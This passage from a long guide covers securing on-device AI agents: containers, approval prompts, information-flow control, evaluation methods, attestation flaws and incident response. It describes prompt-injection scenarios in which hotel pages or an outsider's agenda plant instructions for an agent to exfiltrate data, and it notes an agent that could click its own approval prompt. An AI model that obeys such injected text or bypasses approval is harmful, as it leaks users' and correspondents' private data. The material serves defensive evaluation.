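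Some programmers on the forum Hacker News welcomed a single policy for three operating systems, since setting up each one's sandbox correctly is hard. Others distrusted the large and fast-changing code, and one claimed to have escaped the sandbox but offered no evidence when asked. A more definite gap, identified by the programmer Simon Willison, is that MXC on a Mac can't by itself allow some websites and block others. "Guard against accidents" seems a fair description of MXC until outsiders have tested it properly.

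Users can't switch MXC on for an agent unless its developer has built in support. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, lists OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and OpenClaw among the agents that support it, with Claude Code, Manus and Perplexity expected later. A developer that supports MXC may contain the whole agent, or only its add-ons or the code its model writes. If only the code is contained, the rest of the agent can still read whatever the user's account can. In October, Millward reported that companies would "soon" be able to set policies for these containers through Intune, Microsoft's device-management service.

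A container on the device cannot limit what a signed-in account does elsewhere. CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026) makes this point about developers' accounts, but it also applies to bank accounts. If the policy lets the agent connect to the bank's website and the agent's browser holds a valid session, the container will not block a payment to a thief. The limit has to come from the bank or from the kind of account the agent can use. A virtual card with a €400 spending limit, for example, caps the loss whatever happens on the computer.

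### Which actions need approval

Microsoft aims for Windows users to approve every request for their data and every action. This is less safe than it sounds because people stop reading prompts that appear constantly. Felt, Ha and colleagues found in *Android Permissions* (2012) that 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions an app requested when they installed it. In their online survey, 3% of respondents correctly answered all three questions about what such permissions allowed.

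People don't ignore every warning, however. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined more than 25 million browser warnings shown in everyday use. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, but 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. A warning's design and subject make a large difference to whether people heed it, and the frequency of false alarms probably does too.

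The evidence on agents is newer and harder to interpret. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission requests. Attention usually fades when refusals are this rare, but the figure alone doesn't show that people approve without reading, because 93% of the requests may have been harmless. In 2025, Anthropic found that running the agent in a sandbox reduced prompts by 84% in its own use, since actions that can't reach anything important don't need approval.

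Containment and approval therefore work better together. The container handles the many small steps, and the user decides on the few that can't be undone: payments, messages to other people, permanent deletions and new permissions. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* similarly reserves human confirmation for sensitive actions. One Hacker News commenter suggested starting the agent with very little access and having it list what it was refused, so that the user can review the list later while the agent works on something else.

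A useful approval prompt shows the exact payee and amount, or the full text of the message and its recipient. "Allow Copilot to continue?" doesn't tell the user what they are approving. The prompt also has to appear where the agent can't click it. An agent that controls the user's own screen might be able to press the button itself, but an agent in a separate session should not be able to reach it.

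### What it may send out

The simplest control on outgoing data is a list of websites the agent may connect to. The list keeps the agent from sending data to a thief's server, but it doesn't restrict what the agent sends to permitted sites. For example, an agent allowed to connect to a railway's website could still send it information about the user's clinic.

Information-flow control goes further by tracking where each piece of data came from. The system labels data when it arrives, keeps the label when the agent copies or summarises the data, and checks it before anything leaves. On the Lyon trip, the arrival time would be labelled "railway booking" and the appointment "private calendar". A rule could then let the agent send Marta booking details but block anything that came from the calendar, however the model phrased it.

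*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system designed to keep untrusted text from directing the agent's actions. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program for the task. A second model reads the untrusted pages and emails but can't use tools. It can only return values, such as a price or a time, for the program to use. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks the source of each value and applies the rules. A hotel's page therefore can't add a step that forwards the user's email, though it can still supply a false price.

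CaMeL's protections cause some tasks to fail. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks that includes email, banking and travel, CaMeL completed 77% with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. In Xie and Li's later tests, described earlier, it completed far fewer tasks than their own system, OCELOT. This is partly because OCELOT limits how much an observer can learn, whereas CaMeL was built mainly to keep injected instructions from taking control.

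Strict labels also spread when the agent combines sources. A summary of five sources has to carry the restrictions of all five, and soon the agent can send almost nothing without asking the user, which brings back the problem of too many prompts.

Zhao and colleagues propose building such tracking into the operating system. Their design requires an agent to declare what it will read and where its results may go. If the declaration doesn't mention the network, the agent can't use it. For each pair of source and destination, a rule allows the transfer, forbids it or refers the decision to a person.

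Their design also keeps passwords and session cookies in a separate gateway. The agent could send messages through the gateway, but it would never hold a token that an infostealer could copy from its folder. The combination is attractive, but they only propose an architecture and don't measure its security or overhead. Consumer systems don't yet offer anything comparable, so most users have to approximate it by keeping private sources out of tasks that contact strangers.

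### What app makers can do

App developers can protect their users without waiting for the operating system vendor to act. Signal's Windows app, for example, sets a copy-protection flag that makes chats appear blank in screen captures. This works against Recall and any agent that depends on ordinary screenshots. It may not stop software that gets an app's text in another way, such as through the Windows interface for screen readers.

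The flag can't distinguish an AI agent from a tool that a disabled person needs. Signal warned that screen readers and magnifiers might stop working properly, and lets users turn the protection off after confirming a warning. Blind and partially sighted users may have to choose between reading their messages and keeping them out of Recall. The setting also blocks ordinary screenshots, which someone may need to record a threat. It protects only the device it is on, so if Marta turns it off on hers, the user's messages to her can appear in her screen history.

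Web browsers can stay out of Recall without blocking normal screenshots, because Recall already skips private windows. Brave began marking all of its tabs as private in Windows in 2025. Microsoft offers no equivalent for messaging apps. In their Chaos Communication Congress talk, Signal's leaders Whittaker and Tiwari describe workarounds like Signal's as unsustainable. They want an official "sensitive" mark for apps, which could block agents without affecting screen readers and so would remove most of the workaround's accessibility problems.

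### Whether to hold agents back

Whittaker and Tiwari's argument goes beyond Signal's app. They want controls for individual apps, plain disclosure of what agents read, and protection for researchers who attack these systems. Their argument implies that agents with general access to a device should not be deployed widely until platforms provide all three.

They first argue that an agent in the operating system can expose messages that a secure messaging app promises to keep private, however careful the app's developers and users are. When one person consents to the agent, many others are exposed too, so the usual defence of a risky product, that people are free to choose it for themselves, doesn't apply.

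An agent brings together data that used to be spread across dozens of apps, and no one has a reliable defense against prompt injection. An operating-system update can give such an agent to hundreds of millions of people, many of whom never sought one. Some of the resulting data leaks would be permanent.

Delay has worked before, with Recall, which Whittaker and Tiwari say was redesigned because of public outrage. Such pressure is strongest before people rely on a feature, so a promise to fix the problems after release is worth much less.

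The platform makers reply that people are already using agents. In *Microsoft Execution Containers*, Microsoft describes customers who see only two choices: let an agent reach everything and accept the risk, or do without agents altogether. Many choose unrestricted access, including people who run OpenClaw with the full rights of their own account. Holding back Copilot or Siri would not help these users.

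Only the operating system can properly confine an agent, because limits that the agent enforces on itself fail when the agent does. A managed agent can have its own account, a record of its actions and security updates. Platform work can also make independent tools safer. For example, OpenClaw can now use MXC on Windows. Microsoft says that Defender, the antivirus program included with Windows, now looks for prompt injection on consumers' PCs too, but gives no figure for how much Defender catches.

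This is a stronger argument for releasing containment than for releasing a built-in agent. The two can be released separately, as Microsoft did by making MXC available before the Copilot features that will draw on local files and activity. A company could provide containers for everyone's agents, let apps refuse access, and still wait before offering its own agent to the general public.

A built-in agent reduces total harm only if enough of its users would otherwise have used a more harmful unmanaged tool. If it does a tenth as much harm per user, each person who switches to it prevents nine-tenths of an unmanaged user's harm, and each newcomer who would otherwise have used no agent adds one-tenth. Releasing it then reduces total harm only if it attracts fewer than nine newcomers for every person who switches. If it does half as much harm, it must attract fewer than one newcomer per switcher.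 This calculation leaves out the agent's usefulness, which may justify some added harm to the people who choose it but hardly justifies harm to the people they correspond with.

Two measurements would therefore do most to settle the dispute: the share of a built-in agent's users who had previously given broad access to something else, and the rate of harmful incidents per task for managed and unmanaged agents doing similar work, including harm to people other than the user. The platform makers would be right if most users had already given such access elsewhere and managed agents caused incidents much less often. Whittaker and Tiwari would be right if most users were giving such access for the first time and their agents leaked correspondents' messages about as often as OpenClaw does.

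People new to agents probably far outnumber those switching from another one, because an operating system reaches many people who would never install an agent. Built-in agents should therefore stay off until a user asks for them, and stay out of apps whose developers refuse access.

### Match each protection to an adversary

Most of these protections only restrict the agent. A container keeps it away from the user's files but does little to stop malware from reaching the agent's own files.

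| Protection | Whom or what it helps against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Typing in the facts instead of granting access | Almost everyone, because the agent holds less | Whatever the agent still handles |
| Narrow folders and connectors, no Full Disk Access | Content authors (A0), other apps (A1), cloud operators (A5) | Misuse of the data that remains |
| Process container | Content authors, harmful add-ons, the agent's mistakes | Malware outside the container (A6), signed-in accounts |
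| Separate account and session | The same, and interference with the user's screen | Shared folders, administrators (A4), signed-in accounts |
| Virtual machine | The same, and code that tries to break out | Signed-in accounts. A cloud PC also gives its operator more data |
| Approval of payments and messages | Content authors, mistakes, oversharing with recipients (A2) | A co-user at the keyboard (A3), a user who doesn't read |
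| Information-flow control | Content authors, oversharing with recipients | Badly written rules, false information from a permitted source |
| App-level opt-out | The platform provider's agent, and thieves who copy a screen history | Other people's devices, agents that get the text another way |
| Short retention and a second sign-in | Same-user malware, co-users, repair staff | Anyone who knows the PIN, malware that waits for the sign-in |

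For the Lyon trip, the first and sixth rows provide most of the protection. The user types in the dates and the discount code, and leaves the calendar and mailbox disconnected. On a Windows PC with the preview, the agent runs in its workspace and the user sets its file access to "Never allow", because booking a train and a hotel requires no personal files. On a Mac, the user installs an agent that works without Full Disk Access, or does the search in a browser profile that isn't signed in to anything.

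The user stays signed out of the bank. The agent fills in the hotel booking and stops at the payment page, where the user checks the hotel's name, the dates, the total and the cancellation terms. The user then pays with a virtual card limited to slightly more than the price, or approves the payment on a phone that the agent can't control. A malicious hotel page could still cause the agent to recommend a worse room, but it could not empty the account. Checking the dates also lets the user catch an accidental mistake, such as a booking for the wrong week.

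The user sends Marta the arrival time themselves. If they would rather delegate that too, the agent can draft the message using only the railway booking, and the user reads the whole message before it is sent. Afterwards, the user deletes the agent's note about when they will be away, particularly if someone else at home can open the laptop.

Someone who travels every week may find all this too slow and connect the calendar anyway. A connector that returns only free and busy times would let the agent plan around the clinic appointment without revealing what it is. If the only connector available returns full entries, the user has to decide whether the minutes saved on each trip justify letting the agent read every appointment.

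## Test whether the protections hold

A connector that returns only free and busy times protects the clinic appointment only if it works as its developer describes. Companies often make much broader promises, such as "your data stays private", which nobody can test as worded. Chung and Badhe break such a promise into narrower claims and grade the evidence for each.

### Turn the promise into claims

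The evaluator starts from the feature boundary described earlier, which is one task on one version with named settings. For the Lyon trip, the evaluator might split "your data stays private" into three claims: the agent reads only the conference dates in the calendar, it tells the user before it sends anything to a cloud model, and its extracts and summaries of the organiser's email disappear when the user deletes that email. Any of these claims could be false, and evidence for one doesn't support the others.

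Chung and Badhe use four grades of evidence. The examples in the last column apply them to the claim about deletion.

| Grade | What the evaluator has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | A stated policy | A privacy notice promises deletion |
| E2 | A design or setting that outsiders can inspect | A technical guide lists every store and explains how deletion reaches it |
| E3 | A record of something that ran, or a completed evaluation of limited scope | A tester deletes one email and records that its summary has gone |
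| E4 | A validated test that tries to make the protection fail, states its coverage and uncertainty, and includes a repeat after changes | A tester checks many emails in every store, and does it again after an update |

The grade depends on what the evidence demonstrates. For example, a published log format is only E2 until somebody collects a log, and a research environment is only E2 until somebody runs an experiment in it.

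A separate scale rates the protection itself. Level 0 means it is absent, level 1 that it is broad or nominal, level 2 that it is specific to the feature, and level 3 that the system enforces it and testers have validated it. Level 3 requires E4 evidence for the same claim. Level 0 also requires evidence, because a company that doesn't mention a protection may still have one. When the documents don't settle an important part of a claim, the evaluator records the whole claim as undetermined, so a company can't earn a good score by documenting only the easy part.

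### Four platforms on paper

Chung and Badhe applied the method to two local-model interfaces for app developers (Apple Foundation Models, and Android AICore with Gemini Nano), to Apple Private Cloud Compute and to Microsoft's Recall. They worked from public documents, the latest dated September 2026.

| What they assessed | Foundation Models | Private Cloud Compute | AICore with Gemini Nano | Recall |
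|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on data access | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Limits between contexts and on inferences | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Memory and retention | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Control of tools and cloud fallback | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Accountability, user choice and review of changes | Undetermined | 1 | Undetermined | 1 |

The first two rows reached only level 1 because the documented limits are coarse. Recall, for instance, can filter out particular apps and restricts its snapshots to one account, but neither limit depends on what the user is trying to do. In the fourth row, each platform's documents didn't fully explain notice, such as whether the user learns that a request is going to the cloud.

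Equal scores can also represent very different protections. Private Cloud Compute and AICore reached level 2 for retention because their makers specify that these systems don't keep requests. Recall reached it because Microsoft specifies what Recall keeps and for how long. That difference matters a lot to someone worried about a stolen history.

These scores are based on public documents. Chung and Badhe ran none of the tests they proposed and didn't examine closed software. A product may have undocumented protections, or may not work as documented. Recall's score of 2 for retention doesn't measure whether malware can copy the history after the user signs in. Hagenah's tool showed that it can. The scores also don't cover a complete assistant such as Siri AI or Copilot.

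Chung and Badhe work for Google, which makes one of the four platforms. To find out whether their scoring rules were clear, one of them and a Google colleague each scored all 20 cells, and they agreed on 19. But 12 of the 20 cells were in rows where all four platforms had the same label. They agreed on seven of the other eight. They disagreed on accountability for Google's AICore, which the author scored 1 and the colleague left undetermined. The final table uses the colleague's stricter label, which is mildly reassuring about bias. But the author had also designed the scoring and prepared the list of sources, so the comparison can't show that an outsider would reach the same scores.

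### What outside checks add

Private Cloud Compute has had more outside scrutiny than most such systems, but each check covered only a small part of it. The Ernst & Young (EY) examination mentioned earlier found Apple's controls on setting up the servers effective from May 2025 to April 2026. EY's *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026) gives no opinion on Apple's AI services, excludes the user's device and warns that later changes could invalidate its findings. In June 2026, soon after the period EY examined, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced a large change that would run some requests on Google Cloud, outside Apple's own data centres.

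Tests found that the software Apple ships differed from its documentation. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) examined the part of the system that runs on Macs and iPhones, in versions before macOS 27 and iOS 27. The device decided, without telling the user, whether to send a request to the cloud, and used the cloud even to summarise an email. It had no setting to keep everything local.

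Apple's documents also said that its servers check whether the single-use token authorising a request came from the same device's longer-lived token. When the researchers moved tokens from one Mac to another, the requests still worked, and some "one-time" tokens worked up to five times. They had to switch off system protections on research devices to do this, and it didn't give them access to anyone's requests. Apple clarified its documents but didn't change the checks. Chung and Badhe would grade the documented design E2, but the running system didn't match it.

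Private Cloud Compute relies on attestation, a cryptographic check that lets a device confirm that a server is running approved software before sending it data. Apple has fixed a flaw that, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), might have let an attacker with a privileged position on the network obtain sensitive information. Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* reports that the researcher who found the flaw obtained details about test requests, such as their length and which app had made them. The altered server still passed attestation because the check did not cover the files the researcher had changed. The researcher did this in Apple's research environment, not on servers handling real requests.

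Attestation also can't establish what approved software does with the data. In *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, Husain and Nguyen (2026) built two model servers that processed photographs. Both passed the same checks and returned identical pictures, but one secretly kept about 48 kilobytes of derived data per photograph, enough for the researchers to rebuild a small version almost perfectly. They don't claim that Apple does this, and their experiment assumes that the program that kept the data had been approved. Apple publishes its server software for inspection, so outsiders might catch such a program, but they would have to inspect the software themselves because the user's device can't.

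### Six things to measure

Chung and Badhe propose six measures for testing a working product. The tester fills a clean account with invented data and decides in advance what the agent may use for the task.

| Measure | What the tester counts | A failure on the Lyon trip |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden retrieval | How often the agent uses an item outside the task, out of all its opportunities to do so | It takes a detail from a personal email when only the organiser's invitation was allowed |
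| Leakage between contexts | How often material from one part of the user's life affects another | The clinic appointment changes which hotel it recommends |
| Deletion across copies | How many copies have gone after a set time, out of all the places the tester checked | The email has gone, but its summary remains |
| Overreaching actions | How often a proposed action has a recipient, source or effect that the user didn't intend | It copies a colleague into the message to Marta |
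| Visible routing | How many transfers to a cloud model or the maker leave a visible record of where the data went, what kind it was and how long the recipient keeps it | It sends a screenshot to the cloud and nothing records the transfer |
| Unreviewed changes | How many important changes nobody compared, retested or formally accepted | An update adds the photo library as a source without a review |

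An agent can use a forbidden item without quoting it. To detect this, the tester runs the same task with and without the item. If a hotel recommendation changes when a clinic appointment is removed, the appointment probably influenced it, though the tester needs several runs of each kind because an agent's answers vary even when its data stays the same. The tester should also record how many tasks the agent completes, because an agent that refuses every task would never retrieve a forbidden file but would be useless.

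Users can try a simple version of the deletion test themselves. According to Microsoft, if users find an unfiltered app or website in a Recall snapshot, they can delete all the content captured from it. A user could open a page containing an invented word, delete everything Recall captured from that site and then search for the word. If the word still appears, the deletion has failed, but even if it doesn't, a copy may remain somewhere the search doesn't reach.

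### A meeting assistant, worked through

Chung and Badhe illustrate the measures with an imaginary assistant that prepares its user for a meeting and can draft a follow-up email. The assistant may use one calendar event, the meeting's folder and selected work messages, but not personal mail, chats, screenshots or unrelated files.

The tester plants an invented code word, or canary, in the permitted meeting files and another in personal mail, beside a fact about medical leave. The assistant fails if its draft includes the second code word or mentions the medical leave, even in paraphrase. Finding the first code word in the draft can show that the assistant read the meeting files.

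To test actions, the tester adds an agenda from an outsider that contains instructions to send a confidential note to an outside address. The assistant may summarise the agenda, but those instructions must not be able to add a recipient. If the system blocks the email and logs the attempt, the tester has E3 evidence about that one attempt. To test deletion, the tester removes a meeting note and looks for everything derived from it.

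In a hypothetical test, the assistant has 48 opportunities across 12 runs to use a forbidden item and never does, and none of 12 trials shows leakage between contexts. Real test results often look like this. Chung and Badhe would still call the result inconclusive unless the tester had fixed the coverage in advance and repeated the test after a change.

### What zero failures can show

If trials are independent and an agent fails each one with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit on *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), the value at which this chance falls to 5%.

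| Trials with no failures | Failure rate that the result can't rule out, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 12 | About 22% |
| 48 | About 6% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Despite its perfect record on both measures, the meeting assistant could therefore still fail on forbidden items in about one of every 17 opportunities and leak information between contexts in more than one of every five trials.

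Even these limits may be too optimistic, because they assume that the trials are independent. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing automated decision-making systems, resets its simulator before every trial so that nothing carries over. An agent with a memory file needs to be reset in the same way. The 48 opportunities also came from only 12 runs, presumably with one opportunity per run for each of the four forbidden sources. If an agent that opens personal mail usually opens the chats as well, the 48 opportunities provide little more information than 12 would, and the limit is closer to 22% than to 6%.

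The limit also applies to only one attempt, but an attacker can keep trying. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate what a test with no successes implies about repeated attempts at a dangerous task. In one example, the task has four stages and the agent fails all ten test attempts at each stage. If the agent must start again from the beginning after every failure, these results imply that its chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. If it keeps the stages it has already passed, the same holds for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that attempts in real use are no more likely to succeed than those in the test.

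An agent's memory could preserve an attacker's progress even after an attack is blocked, so a tester should check whether any of the hostile text remains in the memory file.

### What an activity log must record

Several of these measures depend on knowing what the agent did, and its reply isn't enough to show that. Pirch and colleagues note that tool results and other sensitive data can pass through an agent's internal messages without appearing on the user's screen. A useful log records the software version and settings, the sources the agent opened, the requests the system refused, what the agent stored or deleted, and every recipient. For an approval, it should also include the exact text the user saw.

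The order of events matters too. If a log shows that the agent mentioned the clinic to Marta and that the system blocked a message, but not which happened first, nobody can tell whether the block came too late. In a test in *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), leaving out when harm occurred made the estimated upper limit on harm up to two and a half times higher.

They also found that they couldn't decide from past logs whether to adopt either of two new safety checks, even with 7,200 recorded runs. The new checks would refuse a risky action and let the agent try something else, but the logs contained no examples of what it would try. The researchers had to restore saved copies of the system and rerun the cases that the checks would have blocked. Makers testing a new approval prompt likewise shouldn't assume they can predict from old logs how the agent will react to a refusal.

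A complete log shows whom the user writes to, when and about what, so the people who might misuse an agent's memory could misuse its log as well. For companies with many devices, Chung and Badhe propose logging events without the messages, screenshots or inferred facts behind them. They would replace each recipient's name with a code that changes periodically, so analysts can notice a new recipient without building a long history of anyone's contacts. If a device sends no records, analysts must count them as missing and not assume that nothing went wrong.

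A sparse log makes it harder to find out what leaked after a theft. At home, a reasonable compromise is to keep the times, sources and recipients for a few weeks, with references to the original items instead of copies. The log should be kept where the agent can't edit it.

### Repeat the tests after updates

Chung and Badhe would repeat the tests with the same planted data whenever the model, the way it searches, its policies or its optional features change, and compare the results. If data reaches a new recipient, comes from a new source or is kept longer than before, that needs an explanation, even if the model still runs on the device.

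Users may not know when an agent has changed. Zhao, Xu and colleagues warn that a company can replace a tool, or the model behind an unchanged product name, so that earlier logs no longer reflect how the agent behaves. It is therefore worth repeating a few tests after every operating-system update and whenever the agent starts to behave differently. Users should also check that their exclusions and permissions have not changed.

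Random variation makes it harder to compare versions of an agent. If the old version leaked something in one of 20 runs and the new version does so in three of 20, the difference could easily be due to chance. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for retesting agents after changes, uses confidence limits to cap the probability of passing an agent that doesn't meet the required standard.

Few people will run hundreds of trials at home, but they can put an invented medical appointment in a test calendar, ask the agent to send several ordinary messages to their own second address, and check whether any of them mention it. If even one does, that is a good reason to disconnect the calendar. Ten clean messages are only weak reassurance, because an agent that leaks the appointment in about a quarter of such messages could still produce ten clean ones by chance.

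### If stored context or tokens may have been stolen

After a suspected theft, the user should cancel whatever the thief can still use before working out what they may have read. A sensible order for a personal device is:

1. Stop the agent and disconnect the device from the internet. This interrupts any theft in progress and keeps a hijacked agent from sending more, but it doesn't cancel tokens that a thief has already copied.
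2. Use a clean device to secure the main email account, then the bank and other important accounts. Email comes first because other services send password resets there. Change each password and end every open session.
3. Cancel the agent's own access by removing its connectors and replacing its keys. Deleting the agent from the computer may leave these permissions active in the online accounts.
4. Call the bank if the browser was signed in to it, or if card details may have been in the stored context. Ask it to block the card and check recent payments.
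5. Save the agent's logs and a list of its recent actions before erasing anything. Keep them somewhere safe, because they contain much of the same private information as the stolen data.
6. Work out which dates, people and subjects the stolen context covered, and warn anyone whom a thief could now deceive. Before the Lyon trip, that would include Marta and the hotel.
7. Erase the device and reinstall its operating system. Restore documents from a backup made before the theft, but not the agent's memory, add-ons or tokens, which could bring back malware or planted instructions.

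If the cause was a prompt injection and nothing suggests that malware ran, the user may not need to erase the device. They should still cancel the agent's access, read through what it sent and clear its memory. If the agent downloaded and opened a program, it is safer to treat the device as infected.

Someone who suspects a partner or relative should instead start by making the safety plan described earlier, before changing any passwords. Someone using a work computer should instead call their employer's security team immediately and leave the machine on unless the team says otherwise, because turning it off can destroy evidence. If the GDPR applies, the employer generally has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to notify the authorities, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.
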